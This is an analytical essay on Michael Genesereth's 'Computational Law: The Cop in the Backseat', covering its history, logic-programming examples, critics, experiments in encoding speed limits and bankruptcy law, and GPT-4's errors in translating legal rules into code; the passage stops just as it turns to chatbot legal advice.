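# Michael Genesereth's "Computational Law: The Cop in the Backseat"

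## What the essay says and where it came from

*Computational Law: The Cop in the Backseat* (2015) is a short essay by the American computer scientist Michael Genesereth. It addresses the practical problem that laws bind people who have no easy way to find out what those laws require. Genesereth proposes writing rules in a form that computers can apply to facts, and putting the software into the cars, phones and design programs that people already use, so that they get the legal answer before they act. He calls the automation of legal analysis "computational law". The idea was already old in 2015. Genesereth traces it back at least to the 1970s in *What is Computational Law?*, a 2021 post for Stanford's CodeX center. The essay is more distinctive in its proposal for where to put the software.

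Genesereth, born in 1948, has taught at Stanford University since 1979. He works on computational logic, in which computers store facts in formal logic and draw conclusions from them. He is also research director of CodeX, which studies legal informatics, the use of computing in law. He has co-founded several companies, most recently the permitting firm Symbium.

### Dates and versions

The term "computational law" is older than the essay. Nathaniel Love and Michael Genesereth (2005) used it as the title of a conference paper on online commerce. More and more contract terms, business rules and transactions were becoming structured data, and a program that reasoned over this data could give individuals "knowledge of how laws affect their behavior". The later essay applies the same idea to driving.

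In May 2015 Genesereth gave a lunch talk to journalists titled "Computational Law, The Cop in the Backseat" at FutureLaw, a CodeX conference. Stanford lists the essay as a 2015 CodeX white paper. CodeX posted the text of *Computational Law* on its blog on 13 January 2016, with an introductory note in which Monica Bay connects it to the talk.

*The Next Era of American Law Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI* (2020) and *AI and Legal Argumentation* (2020) both date the essay to 2009. Their bibliographies overlap so much that they probably aren't independent sources for that date, and Stanford's listing and Bay's note are evidence against it. An earlier draft may have existed, but 2015 is the better-supported date.

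Two wordings of the abstract survive. One describes the field as concerned with the "mechanization of legal analysis (whether done by humans or machines)", while the blog version has "automation of legal analysis" and no parenthesis. The first wording covers a clerk who works through a benefits form line by line, adding up points and never using discretion. It makes computational law a way of treating rules, whether a person or a computer applies them, while the second makes it a kind of software. Joe Borstein, a Thomson Reuters executive who attended the 2015 briefing and wrote about it in a column for the legal news site Above the Law, also used the word "mechanization". This suggests, but doesn't establish, that Genesereth was using it in May and had switched to "automation" by January.

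### The argument

Genesereth opens with legal questions you might have on a business trip to another state. You are driving on an unfamiliar road and can't find a speed limit sign. You don't know whether the car pool lane is in effect at this hour, or whether you may use your phone while driving, make a U-turn, turn right on red, or park. Back at the hotel, you wonder whether you can order your medicine from a Canadian online pharmacy or send wine to an aunt in Virginia, and when your mother's health insurance pays for nursing at home. Each question has a legal answer, but to get it you have to do a good deal of work or pay an expert.

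Genesereth blames the size and complexity of the rules. Federal, state and local regulations apply at once, along with employers' policies and private contracts. People may agree on general principles but disagree about particular cases, so regulators write longer rules to settle those cases in advance. Even a short rule can be hard to follow. His example, taken from the logician Robert Kowalski, is a clause in a University of Michigan student lease. In one very long sentence, the clause lists the grounds on which the university may end the lease with 30 days' notice, then the exceptions for which 24 hours is enough. A student who leaves the university meets one of the 30-day grounds but is also "no longer enrolled", which is one of the exceptions, and so may get only 24 hours' notice. The logic is simple, but a reader has to hold the whole sentence in mind to follow it. Genesereth's homeowner's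 insurance policy has the same structure, with a statement on page 112 that cancels coverage promised on page 12.

Genesereth then reasons that information technology can reduce these problems to the extent that they are information problems. That qualification matters because software can find the exception on page 112 but can't settle a dispute over what a word in it means. The essay discusses this difficulty among its limitations.

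Genesereth's subject is narrower than legal technology in general. A computational law system does legal calculations. It checks whether a situation complies with the rules, plans an arrangement that would comply, or analyzes the rules themselves for conflicts. His rudimentary example is TurboTax, the American tax preparation program. The user supplies values, and the program computes the tax due, fills in the forms and, on request, explains its results by referring to the relevant parts of the tax code. He excludes Westlaw and LexisNexis because they help people find documents that a human specialist must still read and apply to the case. He also excludes LegalZoom and Rocket Lawyer, which help customers create documents. In the later CodeX post, he says that a computational law system provides "answers, not just documents" and applies regulations to real or hypothetical cases without further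 input from human legal experts.

The word "further" matters because people with legal knowledge still have to put the tax code into the program, though the user doesn't need to hire one of them for each question. The test also concerns what a program does for its user, whatever technique its programmers chose. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that the literature uses "computational law" ambiguously, to mean either any automation of legal reasoning or, as in a passage from the 2005 paper, the application of computational logic to law. Genesereth favors logic as the method, but he includes TurboTax in his essay because of the answers it gives.

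Tax software is perhaps too convenient an example. According to *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it works because its inputs and outputs are mostly numbers, its legal reasoning is mostly arithmetic and its facts are already in digital form. Few of the traveler's questions fit that description. Deciding whether a U-turn is legal at a given corner involves almost no arithmetic, and a program can do it only if it has the car's location, the state's traffic rules and the signs on that street.

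The essay's main proposal is to embed legal analysis in tools that people use for something else. Genesereth sees more potential in this than in separate legal applications that people consult when they have a legal question. He argues that people increasingly shop, ship goods, book travel and deal with government agencies online, so the facts that a legal analysis needs are already in a computer, often one with the resources to apply the rules as well. Users need not type in the facts or even suspect that a legal question has come up. His example is an unfinished Stanford project on design software for architects.

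The orchid example shows that last advantage most clearly. You are walking through the woods in Maine and photograph an attractive flower with your phone. A plant app identifies it as a type of orchid, and at the same moment a legal app warns you that you may not pick it. Hardly anyone thinks of picking a flower as a legal act, so a walker who had to search a legal reference tool for wildflower law would never do so. With the embedded app, you don't need to suspect that a law applies, because taking the photograph triggers the check. Genesereth calls this moment the "point of decision".

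The policeman of the title applies the same idea to driving. Genesereth asks readers to imagine having "a friendly policeman in the backseat" whenever they drive, or an equivalent computer in the dash panel. Either would give the speed limit, point out one-way streets and show where U-turns and parking are legal, which covers much of the traveler's list from the opening page. He adds that pilots already had something similar, to a limited extent, in displays that show restricted areas and areas with special requirements.

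Genesereth argues from convenience until the conclusion, where he makes a stronger claim, that the legal system may come to need this technology to work properly. One function of law is to let people predict the consequences of what they do, and it can't do that if they don't understand it. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution also guarantee due process, which requires that citizens have notice of a rule before the state can charge them with breaking it. Genesereth reports that some legal scholars have argued that when the law becomes too obscure for citizens to understand, they have not received adequate notice and the state cannot charge them.

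He doesn't name these scholars, cite any case, or endorse their view. American courts generally start from the opposite presumption, that ignorance of the law is no excuse. The passage is weak as a constitutional argument but works better as a standard for judging governments, because publishing a rule does little for people who can't work out what it means for them. In *The Legacy of Hammurabi* (2021), a keynote lecture for a conference in Vienna, Genesereth kept the point about prediction and left out the constitutional one.

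The essay ends with Hammurabi, the Babylonian king who had his laws cut in stone around 1750 BC so that people could know what he expected of them and what would follow if they disobeyed. Books and then the internet spread written rules further. Genesereth presents computational law as the next step, now that rules have grown so voluminous that writing them down is no longer enough. (The lecture is more careful about the history. It mentions earlier codes, including that of Ur-Nammu from around 2100 BC, whose laws already took the form of explicit if-then rules.)

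### The cabbage regulations

As one piece of evidence for the size of modern rules, Genesereth quotes a false comparison from an article in *National Review*. The article gives word counts of 66 for the Lord's Prayer, 286 for the Gettysburg Address, 1,322 for the Declaration of Independence and 26,911 for government regulation on the sale of cabbage. No such regulation existed. The comparison is political folklore that the political scientist Barry O'Neill has traced through seven decades.

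According to O'Neill's *Policy folklists and evolutionary theory* (2014), a California businessman gained a monopoly on cabbage seed in 1943, and the Office of Price Administration, the wartime price control agency, capped the price. Its regulation defined cabbage seed as seed used to grow cabbage, and *Reader's Digest* made fun of it. The word counts seem to come from a joke. Full Fact's *The cabbage myth returns* reproduces a telegram that a Kansas business organization sent the agency that year, comparing the Ten Commandments and other famous texts with the 2,611 words a government lawyer had needed for cabbage seed. Full Fact calls this an exaggeration for comic effect, but O'Neill told the BBC for *The great cabbage myth* (2016) that the seed memo was about 2,600 words long.

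The claimed word count grew tenfold in 1951, when the Korean War brought price controls back. The story was now about cabbages in general, at first with a round 25,000 words and soon with 26,911, which looks like an actual count. People then retold it about other products and other governments. In 1977 the broadcaster Walter Cronkite reported it about a European directive on duck eggs. The version that Representative Todd Tiahrt read to the US House in 2005, which O'Neill quotes, has the same numbers as Genesereth's for the Gettysburg Address, the Declaration and the cabbages, and differs by one word on the Lord's Prayer. The *National Review* sentence almost certainly comes from this series of retellings.

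By 2021 Genesereth had become more cautious about the figure. In the Vienna lecture he says the cabbage rules "reputedly" run to 26,911 words, and adds that the length is no sign of bad writing, since rules need detail to deal with special cases. The error barely weakens his argument, because the lease and the insurance policy illustrate the problem better than any word count. He borrowed the cabbage example from people who mostly wanted less regulation, but he is content to keep detailed rules as long as a machine can read them.

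### From adviser to informer

The policeman in the written essay only gives advice, and doesn't issue tickets or report to anyone. Borstein, who attended the 2015 briefing, gives a darker picture in his column. He writes that Genesereth used "The Cop in the Backseat" as a name for the "dark side" of computational law, a device that could detect when you are speeding, turning illegally or driving drunk. It might be a "good cop" who warns you and sends you on your way, or a "bad cop" with zero tolerance. Borstein doesn't make clear which of these words are Genesereth's and which are his own, and his column is meant to be funny. Still, punishment evidently came up at the briefing, though the published essay doesn't mention it.

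It appears in full in *The Cop in the Backseat*, a post Genesereth wrote for Stanford Law School's website in March 2021. He first concedes that a friendly cop is an odd sort of cop, and suggests "Lawyer in the Backseat" or "Driving Instructor in the Backseat" as alternatives. He then describes the other kind, an internet-connected computer that reports each violation to the Department of Motor Vehicles as it happens. He notes that insurers already offer devices that track driving and adjust premiums. A car could go further and show its driver a running balance of fines and insurance charges next to the speedometer, and he wonders whether people would drive more conservatively as they watched the balance grow.

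The two policemen are technically similar, since both compare the car's speed with the speed limit. They differ in who receives the result, and a software update could change that. A driver who welcomes the first policeman therefore has some reason to ask who controls the second.

Genesereth's definition of the field moved in the same direction. In 2015 he listed its tasks as compliance checking, legal planning and regulatory analysis. By 2021 he described its main focus as systems for "assessing, facilitating, or enforcing compliance", wording that *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* still quotes five years later. In the lecture he says automatic enforcement promotes safety and efficiency. He also says it makes punishment less random, which he counts as a benefit because drivers resent being punished for what others get away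 with. He raises privacy as an issue and asks whether it is fair to set different rules for people based on personal characteristics. Audiences often tell him that such a system will never happen. He replies that the question is whether it should, and, if it is a bad idea, how to prevent it.

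## The case for treating law as logic, and the objections

Before a car or a phone can give legal advice, somebody has to write the rules in a form a computer can apply. Genesereth recommends a logic program, a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. He demonstrates the method with an imaginary company's rule that managers can't share an office with their direct subordinates.

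### The office example

John manages Ken and Kat, and Jill manages Mary and Mike. John and Ken are in office 22, while Jill and Kat are in office 24. These facts list people's offices but not their officemates, so the program needs a definition of "officemate" as well as the company's rule. In the notation below, X, Y and Z can stand for any person or office, the arrow means "if" and ∧ means "and".

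```
officemate(X, Y) ← office(X, Z) ∧ office(Y, Z) ∧ X ≠ Y
illegal ← manages(X, Y) ∧ officemate(X, Y)
```

To check compliance, the program searches for people and offices that make every condition of a rule true. If X is John, Y is Ken and Z is office 22, the conditions for "officemate" hold, because John and Ken are different people and both are in office 22. John also manages Ken, so the company's rule applies and the program derives that the arrangement is illegal. In his 2021 Vienna lecture, Genesereth points out that these steps can also serve as an explanation. A user who asks what is wrong can see that John manages Ken and that both are in office 22.

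The computer can also use the same two rules to find a legal arrangement. It goes through possible office assignments and keeps one from which it can't derive "illegal". But the solution Genesereth prints is, by mistake, the same as the original assignment. John and Ken are still together in office 22, which breaks the rule. Moving Ken to office 24 would work, since neither Jill nor Kat is his manager.

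That fix is enough for the essay's list of facts, but the paragraph above the list puts Mike in office 24 with Jill, who manages him. The list omits this second violation because it gives no office for Mike. (The paragraph also says Jill manages "Mark", apparently a slip for Mary.) If Mike is in 24, he and Ken should swap. Six people can be assigned to two offices in 64 ways, but only four are legal, because once the managers have their offices, each subordinate must go in the office without his or her manager. Checking one assignment is easy, but planning takes more work because the number of possible assignments doubles with each new employee.

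These slips don't damage the method, but the missing fact about Mike illustrates a weakness. A program working from the list would report John and Ken but not Jill or Mike. When it finds no violation, it has shown only that none follows from the facts it has. Similarly, a driver whose car has an out-of-date map could get a wrong answer even if the programmers encoded the traffic code perfectly.

Genesereth's third use for the rules is to find sets of them that nobody could obey. His example involves a "skunkworks", a small team that develops experimental products apart from the rest of a company. Suppose every project has a manager and subordinates, and a new rule puts all skunkworks staff in one common room. The manager and subordinates must then share a room, which the older rule forbids, so no assignment satisfies both rules however many rooms the company has. Genesereth doesn't state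 that this assumes the company has a skunkworks project, its manager counts as part of the staff, and the common room counts as an "office". If an open workshop isn't an office, there is no conflict, but the program can't determine whether it is one.

### Encoding the British Nationality Act

As evidence that logic can handle real legislation, Genesereth cites a program that Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues describe in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986). They chose the 1981 Act, which defines British citizenship, partly because it was fairly self-contained and had no case law when they began in 1983. They wanted to apply its rules mechanically to individual cases, and stressed that they hadn't attempted the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning.

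The Act's opening clause fits the method well. A person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a citizen or is settled in the country. In the program, this becomes one conclusion with conditions on the place of birth, the date and the parents. The team had to revise the program to handle later clauses. One gives a right of registration to people who are not citizens under the earlier clauses, so the program had to record when each person became a citizen and under which section. Another counts a man as the father of his legitimate children only, and a third makes a child legitimate if the parents later marry. The team therefore had to replace "parent" with "parent on a given date" in every rule that mentioned parents.

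For vague terms such as "good character", Sergot and colleagues had the program give a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Genesereth lists three other kinds of provision that didn't fit easily: those that depend on official belief ("the Secretary of State is satisfied that"), on defaults ("unless the contrary is shown") and on references to other parts of the Act. He adds that regulations from different sources can leave gaps or contradict each other. He says these problems "have largely been addressed" by well-understood extensions of the language.

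That is closest to true for cross-references, some of which the 1986 team handled by attaching section numbers to the program's conclusions. Defaults are harder. Under the Act, an abandoned newborn found in the country counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. The program treats whatever it can't prove as false, so it concludes that the child is a citizen if it can't prove otherwise. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program*, an assessment by a European research project on computational law, notes that the logic sometimes reversed the intent of the legislation. The team's repairs depended on certain assumptions continuing to hold. Researchers have since developed defeasible logic, which suits legal defaults much better because new information can overturn an earlier conclusion.

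Rules that depend on an official's belief raise a different problem. A program can record that the Secretary of State is satisfied about something and reason from that, but it can't form the belief for the Secretary. Gaps and contradictions in the rules also need a person with authority to resolve them. Software may find two conflicting rules, as in the skunkworks case, but a lawmaker or a court has to decide which one prevails.

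Genesereth's claim is therefore fair for much of the notation but too generous about the practice. In *Scoping AI & Law Projects*, Merigoux (2023), a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, similarly credits the field with strong theoretical results, including defeasible logic, but says that applying them to real law has gone poorly. One reason is that statutes are often badly organized, and a program that follows the text closely inherits the bad organization. Kowalski's later Logical English lets people write logic programs as restricted English sentences, and *LE for LA* shows the Nationality Act's opening clause running in it. The English wording makes the rules easier to read, but the 1986 program could already express that clause.

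The program was influential nonetheless. Philip Leith, an early critic, recalls in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* that it helped make Prolog, the programming language the team used, the de facto standard for such systems in Britain. Merigoux quotes Leith's later judgment that the legal expert systems of the 1980s had no success at all.

### The limits Genesereth admits

Genesereth concedes several difficulties that come from the nature of law and that better notation wouldn't remove. He aligns computational law with legal formalism, the view that written rules settle cases without the judge weighing the interests afresh. Computational law treats the text as final, on the assumption that the people who wrote it have already weighed those interests. He contrasts formalism with legal realism, which he says permits "arbitrary discretion". That is unfair to the realists, whose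 main claim was about how judges actually decide cases.

Genesereth expects computational law to suit civil law countries, where he says courts take statutes more or less literally, better than common law countries, where judges develop the law as they decide cases. But he argues that even the United States has many categorical rules, for instance in building codes, export controls, workplace safety and companies' expense policies. He adds that regulators may write more such rules once the technology is established.

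*The Variable Determinacy Thesis* (Surden, 2011) offers a better defense of treating law as logic than formalism does. Harry Surden, a law professor at the University of Colorado, led the unfinished Stanford project for architects and credits Genesereth with inspiring the article. He argues that how predictable a legal outcome is depends on how much choice the official deciding it has. An official may be able to choose which law applies, how to read it and whether to make an exception, and each choice adds uncertainty. Predictability therefore varies from one area of law to another, which is his "variable determinacy thesis". In a study he cites, constitutional experts predicted US Supreme Court decisions correctly only 59% of the time. By contrast, the Internal Revenue Service routinely accepts the results of tax software.

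On this account, tax software works partly because officials rarely reopen the question of which rules govern an ordinary return, though they could. A programmer can't learn this from the text of the tax code alone, and so has to know how officials behave as well as what the rules are.

Surden treats predictability as necessary but not sufficient for automation, and thinks predictable areas probably make up a fairly small share of the law. Lawmakers could enlarge that share by restricting discretion, but he warns that in many areas, if not most, the loss of flexibility and fairness might make this undesirable. That is a good reason for caution about Genesereth's hope for more categorical rules. Even speed rules can require judgment. A driver below the posted limit is usually within the law, as Surden says, but New York also requires a speed that is reasonable for the conditions. A computer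 that correctly displays a posted limit of 65 miles per hour may therefore still mislead a driver in thick fog.

"Reasonable" is an example of open texture, the vagueness at the edges of legal words. Genesereth illustrates it with a standard example from legal philosophy, a sign that reads "No vehicles in the park". Is a skateboard, a baby stroller or a horse a vehicle? Does a helicopter break the rule if it hovers at ten feet, or if it flies over at a hundred? In the 2021 lecture he explains why lawmakers don't define "vehicle" more precisely. They can't foresee new technology such as motorized skateboards, they sometimes leave a word vague to reach a compromise, and a complete list of exceptions would make the law very complicated.

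His solution is to have users make these judgments when they enter the facts, or to avoid areas of law where vague terms are common. The 1986 program handled "good character" in much the same way. COHUBICOL points out that only a court or tribunal can settle what such a term means, and the user may guess differently.

This solution also works poorly for embedded law, whose advantage is that users don't have to notice legal questions. They lose much of that advantage if they have to say whether a skateboard is a vehicle, and otherwise the programmer has already decided for them. The case for embedded law is therefore strongest for rules that have few vague terms and depend on facts that sensors or databases can supply, such as rules about one-way streets.

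The last limit, which Genesereth calls "a serious challenge", is that lawyers often argue by analogy from earlier cases, while computational law, as he defines it, can only deduce conclusions from rules. He accepts that it can't be used where a case calls for analogy. Sometimes, though, courts have ruled on a vague provision so often that their decisions amount to a set of firm rules, which programmers can encode along with the statute. If courts had already ruled on skateboards, bicycles and horses in a park, a program could apply those rulings, but it would have no ruling to apply to an electric scooter.

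### The critics

Researchers still use Genesereth's definition of the field, but his confidence in the idea has met more resistance. Merigoux, who criticizes the essay by name, agrees that legal complexity is a real problem but objects that Genesereth goes straight to a technical solution without looking at how lawyers and ordinary people deal with complexity now. He calls this "textbook techno-solutionism". He also points out that Genesereth admits the problem of open texture and then imagines legal apps everywhere, even in the woods of Maine.

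The charge is partly right. The essay doesn't study how drivers or tenants find out about the law, or what they would do with an automatic answer. But Genesereth limits his claim to "information problems", and Merigoux quotes this qualification without discussing it. The traveler who can't find a speed limit sign lacks information, and supplying it doesn't require a theory of government.

Merigoux's technical objection is more damaging. Genesereth argues that ordinary programming needs one program for checking and another for planning, while a single set of logical rules can do both and explain the results. The office example supports this on a small scale, but Merigoux doubts that it works for large systems. Programmers of a payroll or benefits system have to decide how to round numbers and handle missing data, and these decisions change the result. He argues that a model meant for every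 purpose is unlikely to be precise enough for any critical one, and that researchers can't properly test a model without knowing what it is for. If a tool's answers are often wrong, he doesn't accept the defense that it only "assists" people. Merigoux presents this as a position paper and says that his claims, which rest on engineering experience rather than a measured failure rate, need more research.

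In *Code-Driven Law* (2020), Mireille Hildebrandt, a law professor in Brussels, makes a legal objection to the whole practice of putting legal norms into code, citing Genesereth's essay in a footnote as one example of computational law. A programmer has to remove ambiguity before a computer can apply a rule, which means choosing one interpretation in advance. Courts can adapt a written law to circumstances that nobody foresaw, but code keeps the old interpretation until someone rewrites it. Programmers can add exceptions, but always after the events that call for them. Hildebrandt considers the ambiguity of legal language useful because it lets people contest an authority's reading of a rule and obliges the authority to give reasons.

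This objection is stronger when a program's output is the decision, because the programmer has then in effect interpreted and applied the law before any judge has heard the case. If the output is a message on a dashboard, a court can still interpret the statute itself.

Laurence Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* is mainly about Rules as Code, the practice of publishing official rules in a form that computers can run, and doesn't address Genesereth's essay. Diver distinguishes legalism, which treats laws as commands to follow, from legality, which also gives people a say in what the rules mean in their own case. Software that checks a draft law for faulty logic can help legality, since people can still argue about the finished text, but software that applies the law to individuals may leave them no chance to argue. Diver cites a report by the Child Poverty Action Group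 on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The charity found that the computer system's version of the rules differed from the legislation, and that staff weren't free to work around the errors, for instance by accepting an early claim when fairness called for it.

### Advice and enforcement

Genesereth offers two replies to objections of this kind in the lecture, though he gave it before Merigoux's paper appeared and names none of these critics. He compares legislation to programming and the work of courts to debugging. Judges deal with the ambiguities and exceptions that lawmakers missed, and their precedents repair the law for later cases, while computers can apply the rules in the meantime.

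Courts can correct the mistakes of a device that punishes more easily than those of the friendly policeman, which only advises. A driver can appeal a wrongful fine, but a walker whose phone wrongly tells her not to pick a flower will probably leave it alone. No case then reaches a judge, so the overcautious advice could remain in the program for years.

But courts can correct an enforcement system only if people can reach them. Hildebrandt expects automated decisions to produce a surge of litigation and fears that governments would respond by restricting appeals. Genesereth weakens his own reply by predicting that adjudication may become at least partly automated before long. He is more cautious in his 2021 post for CodeX, where he says computational law won't eliminate the need for human legal professionals in the foreseeable future.

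His other reply is an analogy with physics. He says Newtonian mechanics is wrong, but people use it in 99.99% of their daily lives and have special techniques for the rest. Encoded law could be a useful approximation in the same way. But physicists know where Newton's theory fails and how large the error will be, and nobody has a comparable guide to an encoded traffic code. The 99.99% figure describes mechanics and isn't evidence about law. These objections don't affect his more modest point that imperfect rules can still be worth explaining to the people who have to follow them.

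Most of Hildebrandt's fears apply to enforcement. In one of Genesereth's own examples, a man breaks the speed limit while driving his pregnant wife to the hospital. If the car only warns him, he can ignore it and explain himself to a police officer or a judge. If it fines him automatically, he must appeal unless a programmer anticipated this exception. If it prevents him from speeding, an appeal comes too late.

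Merigoux's doubts about accuracy apply to both kinds of system, since bad data or a badly encoded rule can mislead a driver as easily as penalize one. Diver's concern about contestability also applies to advice when people treat it as a ruling. He thinks this is most likely among people who can't afford a lawyer's second opinion. Diver accepts that such tools can help people if they make clear that the answer is one interpretation with no legal force. A tax program has plenty of room for that explanation, but a dashboard or a phone alert about an orchid may have room only for the answer.

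## Experiments in turning law into code

To tell drivers that they are speeding, Genesereth's dashboard policeman only has to compare the car's speed with the speed limit. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested whether different programmers who encode a rule this simple write programs that apply it the same way.

### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

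Three researchers from the US military academy at West Point and one from an Alabama law school asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks for the job. They received speed readings from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a file of realistic speed limits that the researchers had compiled by hand. Each student, working alone, wrote a program that counted the violations in an hour-long commute and issued mock tickets.

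One group had to implement "the letter of the law" and another its intent. A third group worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy. The researchers also explained this specification aloud.

The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) later wrote in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that the one-hour trip could have produced more than 500 tickets. At most two police cars watched that route on any given day, and often none did.

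The programmers all had the same numbers, so their results differed because of questions that the law leaves open. An officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket, so nobody has to decide how many offenses a whole drive contains. Suppose a car that records its speed every second is in a 65 mph zone. It does 67 for ten seconds, drops to 65 for one second, then does 68 for five. A program issues 15 tickets if it counts every reading over the limit as an offense, two if it counts each unbroken stretch of speeding, and none if it allows the 5 mph or so over the limit that most police officers ignore.

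The data also contained speeding that the driver could hardly have prevented, since on hilly stretches the car went over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's post takes this as a reason to allow a margin. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who would agree if she could write in an exception for herself.

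The experiment covered one car on one commute, and the programmers had no legal training. Their programs would have been more consistent if a traffic authority had specified how to count offenses. Shay and her colleagues warned against leaving such decisions to outside contractors, because details that look technical can require someone with the authority to make rules. They recommended a standards body for automated enforcement and code that anyone can examine.

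Most of the students' disagreements were about punishment, so the result is less damaging to the essay than it first appears. A dashboard can display the speed limit without determining whether a drive contains two offenses or 15. To warn the driver, it needs a threshold, which doesn't have to be the posted limit. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for self-driving cars, describes a project that built in a 5% tolerance to match real enforcement. At a posted 65 mph, that means no violation until 68.25. Genesereth says law is for prediction. A friendly policeman with the same tolerance would predict the legal consequences of driving at 67 more accurately than one who went by the sign, but he would be applying a limit that no legislature had passed.

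Sports officials face the same choice. *Inside Baseball* (2026) examines the automated system for calling balls and strikes and finds a deliberate gap between a clear rule and the way the technology enforces it. So even when a rule is precisely worded, the people who build a system to enforce it still have to make policy.

Vague wording is sometimes less of an obstacle than it seems. German law requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" from the car ahead, and the courts had already done much of the interpreting. The survey describes a team that worked with legal experts to encode the requirement from court rulings and a German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in meters, which gives 50 meters at 100 km/h.

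### Adding a lawyer to the team

That suggests pairing the programmer with a lawyer as a remedy for the speed-limit problem. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Code-ifying the Law* with fifteen teams working on the same excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code. Five teams had one computer scientist, four had two, and six had a computer scientist and a legal expert. The computer scientists were advanced undergraduates or graduate students, and the legal experts were upper-level law students.

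Each team had to build a tool in which a layperson enters facts about their circumstances and learns how the law applies to them. Such a tool is much closer to Genesereth's proposal than a ticket machine is. The researchers collected over 100 hours of screen recordings, along with conversations, messages and successive versions of the code, and analyzed how each team reached its result.

Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, and they tended to make the law stricter than it is. The teams with a legal expert had the same problem. Escher and colleagues attribute this to training. Computer scientists learn to reason within a fixed set of rules, while lawyers learn to weigh a rule's moral, economic and political setting. The mixed teams had no good way to combine the two approaches. The participants didn't notice the errors in their own tools, and the computer scientists in particular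 were overconfident in the tools.

Six mixed teams of students are a small sample, and experienced lawyers with months to test a product might do better. The researchers reply that many real projects also have short deadlines and staff trained in only one of the two fields. The excerpt they chose mixed clear provisions with vague ones, so the result doesn't show that teams would fail on a purely numerical rule. Flawed translations do reach the public. Colorado's benefits system asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared in no relevant law or administrative guidance.

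Overly strict advice could go uncorrected, like the mistaken orchid warning, because people wrongly told that bankruptcy law offers no relief may never apply for it.

To find such errors, a reviewer needs to check how the programs answer test cases and whether someone can trace each rule back to the text. Comparing two teams' code isn't enough, because the same law can be coded in different ways. One programmer may treat "research or study" in a copyright exception as a single condition, while another splits it in two. Similarly, "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two. Programs that differ in these ways still give the same answers in every case. In *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) observe that translating legal text into rules implicitly involves explaining the text, and they propose a method for doing the translation.

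### Letting a language model do the encoding

Encoding by hand is also slow. A proficient coder gets through perhaps four or five pages of legal text a day, and Genesereth's traveler is subject to federal, state and local rules at once. Encoding would be much easier if the computer could read the statutes itself.

In his 2021 lecture, Genesereth called this a good idea but "not practical", for two reasons. First, language software was unreliable. It could handle a command to set a timer, but a colleague had seen Google translate a line from *The Barber of Seville* as "Dunkin Donuts indeed". Second, natural language is ambiguous, however good the software is. In the sentence "There is a girl in the room with a telescope", the telescope may belong to the girl or to the room, and only the context shows which.

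The complaint about reliability was fair in 2021 but has quickly become outdated. The point about ambiguity still holds, but it applies equally to human coders, who must also decide what the telescope sentence means before they can write a rule. Ambiguity is a reason to care who translates the law and how openly they do it, rather than an objection to machines in particular.

In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, James Wiles tested the January 2024 version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He gave it four English rules to translate into a formal logic that pairs conditions with the obligations they produce. Three of the four translations ran without errors but encoded the wrong rule.

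One rule said that people who are not wearing a tie, or who are blond, ought to leave the room. GPT-4 wrote a program for the rule and four test cases, but an error made the program order everybody out. In three of the tests the person did have to leave, so the program appeared to work. Only the test with Alice, who wore a tie and wasn't blond, exposed the error, and both GPT-4 and Wiles missed it.

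Another rule obliged a secretary to write down any action that a manager is obliged to perform. The program never checked whether the person was a manager. GPT-4 wrote in a comment on one test that there should be no obligation, since Dave wasn't a manager, but the program imposed one. The third failure involved a rule requiring satellites to stay more than 200 kilometers from the International Space Station. GPT-4 used a function that measures distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometers directly above the station counted as zero kilometers away.

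The remaining rule, "Every man is obliged to run", came out usable but clumsy, because the program treated anyone it was asked about as a man. Wiles found the three serious errors only when he went back over the work for publication, though he had been looking for mistakes all along. The model usually fixed the mistakes he pointed out within two or three rounds.

Four rules in a single session, with no repeated trials and one judge, aren't enough to estimate an error rate, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Wiles expects newer models to translate better. Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026) report that they already do in *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, a paper for the Computing Research Association. They write that earlier language models needed extensive expert checking, but that better models, new training methods and "agentic workflows", in which a model works through a task in many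 steps, have made extracting structured information from complex regulations significantly more reliable. They also point to a program at DARPA, the US defense research agency, that aims to automatically translate obligations, permissions and prohibitions from ordinary language into logic.

This general assessment of the technology gives no estimate of how many silent errors remain. Still, current models should avoid much of what went wrong in 2024. A model that runs its own code and compares each result with the expected one would catch the contradiction about Dave, and probably the problem with Alice too. Chaudhri and colleagues nevertheless treat the natural-language regulation as the authority on what the law means, and the code as a supporting tool.

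Better programming doesn't settle the questions that divided the 52 students. If a speed-limit statute doesn't specify whether ten seconds of speeding is one offense or ten, no model can determine the answer from the text, but it could flag the gap for someone to resolve. Models also make it easy to repeat the 2013 experiment on any statute. An agency could have them produce fifty independent encodings, run them all on the same cases and see where the results differ. Those differences would show officials which decisions they still had to make. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since copies of one model may share the same misreading.

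### Answers without encoded rules

A person with a legal question can also skip the encoding and ask a chatbot. The chatbot gives answers in place of documents, as Genesereth wanted, but it composes them from its training and perhaps a web search, whereas a logic program would derive them from formal rules.

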